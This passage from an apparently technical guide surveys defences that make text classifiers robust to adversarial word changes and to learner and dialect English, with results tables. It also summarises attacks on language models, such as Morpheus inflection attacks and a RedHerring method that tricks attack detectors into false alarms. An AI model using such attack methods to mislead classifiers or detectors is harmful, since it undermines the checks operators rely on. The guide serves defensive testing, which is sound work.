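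The ATINTER paper doesn't include tests on learner or dialect text, where rewriting is riskier because small corrections can reverse an opinion. A program that expects learners to drop articles might change "few good jokes" to "a few good jokes", and one that doesn't know African American English might change "Nobody didn't like it" to "Everybody liked it". A tester can measure how often this happens by asking learners or speakers of the dialect to label a sample of texts before and after rewriting.

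Rewriting also removes the dialect, so a platform that stores or displays the rewritten text replaces the writer's own words. An operator who uses this defence should give the rewritten text only to the classifier and keep the original for everything else.

### Separating words from their endings

In *Mind Your Inflections!*, Tan and colleagues changed BERT's input with base-inflection encoding, which replaces each inflected noun, verb or adjective with its base form and a symbol for the inflection. "Took" becomes "take" plus a past-tense symbol, and "taking" becomes "take" plus an "-ing" symbol. A wrong inflection then changes only the symbol and leaves the base word intact. The ordinary tokeniser processes the result, so the method works with existing models after fine-tuning.

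The researchers ran a separate Morpheus attack against each version of BERT. These are the accuracies on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another:

| Version of BERT | Familiar kinds of writing | Under attack | New kinds of writing | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.44 | 58.70 | 83.59 | 59.75 |
| Adversarially fine-tuned | 83.86 | 83.87 | 83.86 | 75.77 |
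| Base-inflection encoding | 83.01 | 76.11 | 83.50 | 76.64 |
| Base-inflection encoding, one more epoch | 82.21 | 81.05 | 83.36 | 81.04 |

The new encoding recovered most of the lost accuracy and lowered accuracy on standard text by less than half a point. It protected the model about equally well on both kinds of writing, while fine-tuning protected it less on writing unlike the training data. The 83.87 for the fine-tuned model is hard to believe, because it implies that Morpheus changed almost no correct labels. If that figure is wrong, the gap between the two kinds of writing may be smaller than it appears.

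The encoding undid much less of the damage in translation. It raised the BLEU score under attack from 14.71 to 17.77, still far below the 29.61 on standard text.

One weakness is that the program relies on a part-of-speech tagger to recognise each ending, and unusual grammar can mislead the tagger. In "it could turns out even better", the tagger labelled "turns" as a singular noun, so the program didn't separate the ending. When Tan and colleagues replaced all the ending symbols with a single placeholder, accuracy on MNLI under attack rose from 76.11% to 80.17%, but the BLEU score for translating standard text fell from 29.61 to 28.14. The placeholder also discards tense and number, so it would be a poor choice for any classifier whose labels depend on them.

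The method also does nothing for missing articles, multiple negation or word order. Its effect on real dialect is uncertain because Tan and colleagues had no labelled dialect texts for these tasks. Instead, they measured how well BERT predicted hidden words in interviews with African American speakers and in posts from a Singapore forum. They used pseudo-perplexity, a version of perplexity for models like BERT. After further training on standard English, the model with the new encoding had a pseudo-perplexity 35% to 50% lower than the ordinary model's. This suggests it handles dialect better but doesn't show that a classifier based on it would give better labels.

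### Adding adapters for dialect rules

In *DADA*, Liu, Held and Yang (2023) dealt with a wider range of grammar by adding adapters to a trained model. Each adapter is a small module for one dialect feature. To train the adapter for negative concord, for example, they applied only that Multi-VALUE rule to the training texts. They trained nearly 200 adapters this way without changing the original model.

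A further component, the fusion layer, then learns how much weight to give each adapter for a particular text:

combined output = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₙvₙ,

where v₁ to vₙ come from the n adapters and the weights s₁ to sₙ add up to 1. A sentence with a dropped "are" should give more weight to the adapter for that feature. For standard English, the researchers included a null adapter, which leaves the original model's output unchanged. Because the weights depend on the features in each text, the system doesn't need to know which dialect the writer speaks.

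The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI. The middle column gives its accuracy after a simpler fix, in which the researchers fine-tuned the whole model on texts rewritten with all the dialect rules at once.

| Dialect | Original RoBERTa | Fine-tuned | With adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appalachian | 83.70 | 85.72 | 86.00 |
| Chicano | 84.91 | 86.33 | 86.70 |
| Singapore | 80.62 | 85.00 | 84.59 |
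| Indian | 82.00 | 85.09 | 85.37 |
| African American | 83.95 | 84.44 | 85.50 |
| Standard American | 86.57 | 86.72 | 87.16 |

The adapters raised accuracy on the five dialects by an average of 2.6 points (the paper gives 2.16%) without harming standard English. But they beat simple fine-tuning by only 0.3 points, about the margin of error on each average, and increased the model from 125 million parameters to 316 million, so fine-tuning is the better first choice for most testers. Adapters make more sense for an operator who expects to add dialects, since Liu and colleagues could reuse existing adapters and retrain only the fusion layer.

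The method also raised the accuracy of FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, from 92.1% to 93.7% on film reviews rewritten in African American English. A single adapter trained on all the features reached 92.9%.

The same rules produced both the training and test texts, so these results can't show how the adapters would perform on real dialect writing. The researchers also didn't run a worst-case search. A tester who uses adapters or fine-tunes on synthetic dialect should retest with texts written by speakers of the dialect and with a worst-case search limited to that dialect's features.

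### Flagging unusual texts

Some defences add a detector that checks text for signs of an attack, such as rare words or high perplexity, and rejects suspicious text or sends it to a person. The detector may disproportionately flag learners and dialect speakers, because their writing differs from the text most language models are trained on.

Suppose a site receives 10,000 reviews, 20 of them from attackers. One honest writer in ten is a learner. The detector catches 90% of the attacks but flags 2% of honest fluent writers and 15% of honest learners (the figures are invented).

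| Writers | Reviews | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent and honest | 8,982 | 180 |
| Learners and honest | 998 | 150 |
| Attackers | 20 | 18 |

Learners wrote 43% of the flagged reviews, and only about 5% are attacks. If the site deletes every flagged review, it loses 15% of its learners' reviews to stop 18 attacks.

Real dialects also differ in how predictable they are to a model. Tan and colleagues found that BERT's pseudo-perplexity was much higher on the Singapore posts than on the African American interviews. They suggest this is partly due to Singapore English's different grammar, loan words and particles such as "lah". A detector with one perplexity threshold would probably mistake Singapore speakers for attackers more often than African American speakers.

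Attackers can also exploit the detector. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) altered texts so that detectors wrongly reported an attack while the classifiers still gave the right label. This lowered the detectors' accuracy by 20 to 71 points.

Looking for signs of an attacker's search, such as a stream of near-identical texts, is safer than looking for unusual English, because a learner usually submits a review only once. If an operator still wants to flag texts by style, someone who knows the variety of English should check each flagged text, and the tester should report the flagging rate separately for learners and for each dialect.

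### Does robustness carry over to other changes?

A classifier that withstands one kind of change may still fail on another. ATINTER, a rewriter trained only on synonym attacks, gave BERT some protection against character changes but almost none against BAE, which takes its replacement words from a language model. The rewriter trained on film reviews also helped a news classifier, raising the share of articles that withstood TextFooler from 18.2% to 30.8%. The share rose only from 1.1% to 2.8% on MNLI.

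In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026), Srivastava and Chiang tested whether artificial changes to text prepare a model for real dialects. They gave Llama-2-7B, a 2023 language model, further general training on German, Italian and Arabic text. They trained some versions on text with random character changes, random replacement words or other artificial alterations. They then trained small classifiers on standard text only and tested them on dialects.

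Scores improved in 43 of 45 comparisons with the original model, by an average of 3.0 points. However, those comparisons include models that received further training on unaltered text. The table averages the published scores over the nine tasks, which use two different measures.

| Further training | Average dialect score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | – |
| Unaltered text | 51.4 | 2.8 |
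| Random character changes | 52.9 | 4.3 |
| Random replacement words | 51.4 | 2.8 |
| Sound-based spelling changes | 51.3 | 2.7 |
| Unusual word splits | 50.8 | 2.2 |

Most of the gain therefore came from having more text in the language. Only the random character changes beat unaltered text on average, by 1.5 points, and their advantage on Arabic sentiment was just 0.2 points.

Character changes helped most in German, where the tested dialects differ from the standard mainly in spelling. They raised the score for recognising what a user wants from 65.4, with unaltered text, to 71.2. The study doesn't cover English, and training on misspellings may do little for dialect grammar written in standard spelling.

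To check whether a repair carries over to new types of error, a tester can leave one type out of the training. Suppose a classifier fails on agreement errors, missing articles and wrong prepositions. The tester trains it on the first two and retests it on wrong prepositions. If it still fails on them as often as before, the repair probably covers only the types of error in the training texts, and untested types may still cause failures.

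### Larger models and more varied training data

Replacing an old classifier with a larger language model may also help, but larger models are not always more robust. In hate-speech tests by Malik and colleagues, dialect changed fewer of GPT-4-turbo's labels than of the smaller Llama-3-8B's. On the learner-English mathematics problems of Liu, Yang and colleagues, however, performance fell about equally for stronger and weaker models.

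Adding an instruction about dialect is easy but can make a model perform worse. In May 2023, Liu and colleagues told ChatGPT that it was a native speaker of African American English before giving it tasks in a synthetic version of the dialect. Its accuracy on film reviews fell from 95.0% to 91.6%, and it did worse on all the other tasks too. Newer models may respond differently, so a tester should compare the results of any such instruction with those of the original one.

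More varied training data has also given mixed results. In *DiaLLM* (2026), Painter, Srirag and colleagues further trained three language models on about 20 million tokens of speech and writing from 18 varieties of English. They then retrained the models to follow instructions, without using synthetic dialect. The table shows scores before and after both steps. The dialect sentiment test covers British, Indian and Australian English, and the synthetic tasks use African American English.

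| Model | Dialect sentiment | Synthetic dialect tasks | Standard English tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.1 → 90.2 | 56.1 → 65.6 | 68.4 → 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.1 → 84.7 | 43.2 → 43.8 | 52.9 → 49.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 85.2 → 82.5 | 52.8 → 43.7 | 62.8 → 50.8 |

Only Qwen clearly improved on dialect, and all three models did worse on the standard tasks. The additional text was mostly formal or semi-formal, such as legal proceedings and scripted broadcasts, so it may not have prepared the models for casual reviews. For a review classifier, a smaller collection of labelled reviews by learners or dialect speakers might be more useful than a large general one. The experiment didn't include a worst-case search, so even Qwen's gains are little evidence of how well it would withstand a determined attacker.

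### Matching the repair to the cause

The table links the causes a tester may have found to the repairs most likely to help. Every retest should also include standard text and real writing by the people the repair is meant to help.

| Cause of the failure | Repair to try | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word endings | Fine-tune on random endings at learners' rates; try base-inflection encoding if the failures continue on new kinds of writing | A new Morpheus search, including texts from a source absent from the training data |
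| One dialect feature, such as negative concord | Add training pairs that differ only in that feature; consider adapters if more dialects will follow | A new search limited to one dialect, with speakers checking the results |
| An association between non-standard grammar and one label | Add the same changes to texts with every label; have people who know the dialect correct biased labels | Failure rates for each label, and sentences that express no opinion |
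| Unfamiliar dialect words | Add labelled texts by speakers of the dialect | New texts containing dialect words absent from the training data |
| Spellings that the tokeniser splits into many pieces | Train further on real dialect spellings and random character changes | Spellings absent from the training data |
| Several errors that cause a failure only together | Train on texts with combinations of errors found in real writing | A new beam or genetic search with the same cap on changes |
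| Failures in a classifier that the tester can't retrain | Correct as few words as possible before classification, or compare another model | A new search against the corrector and classifier together, with readers checking the meaning |
| Altered texts that no longer deserve their original label | Change the attack's rules and leave the classifier alone | The same search under the new rules, followed by a new validity check |
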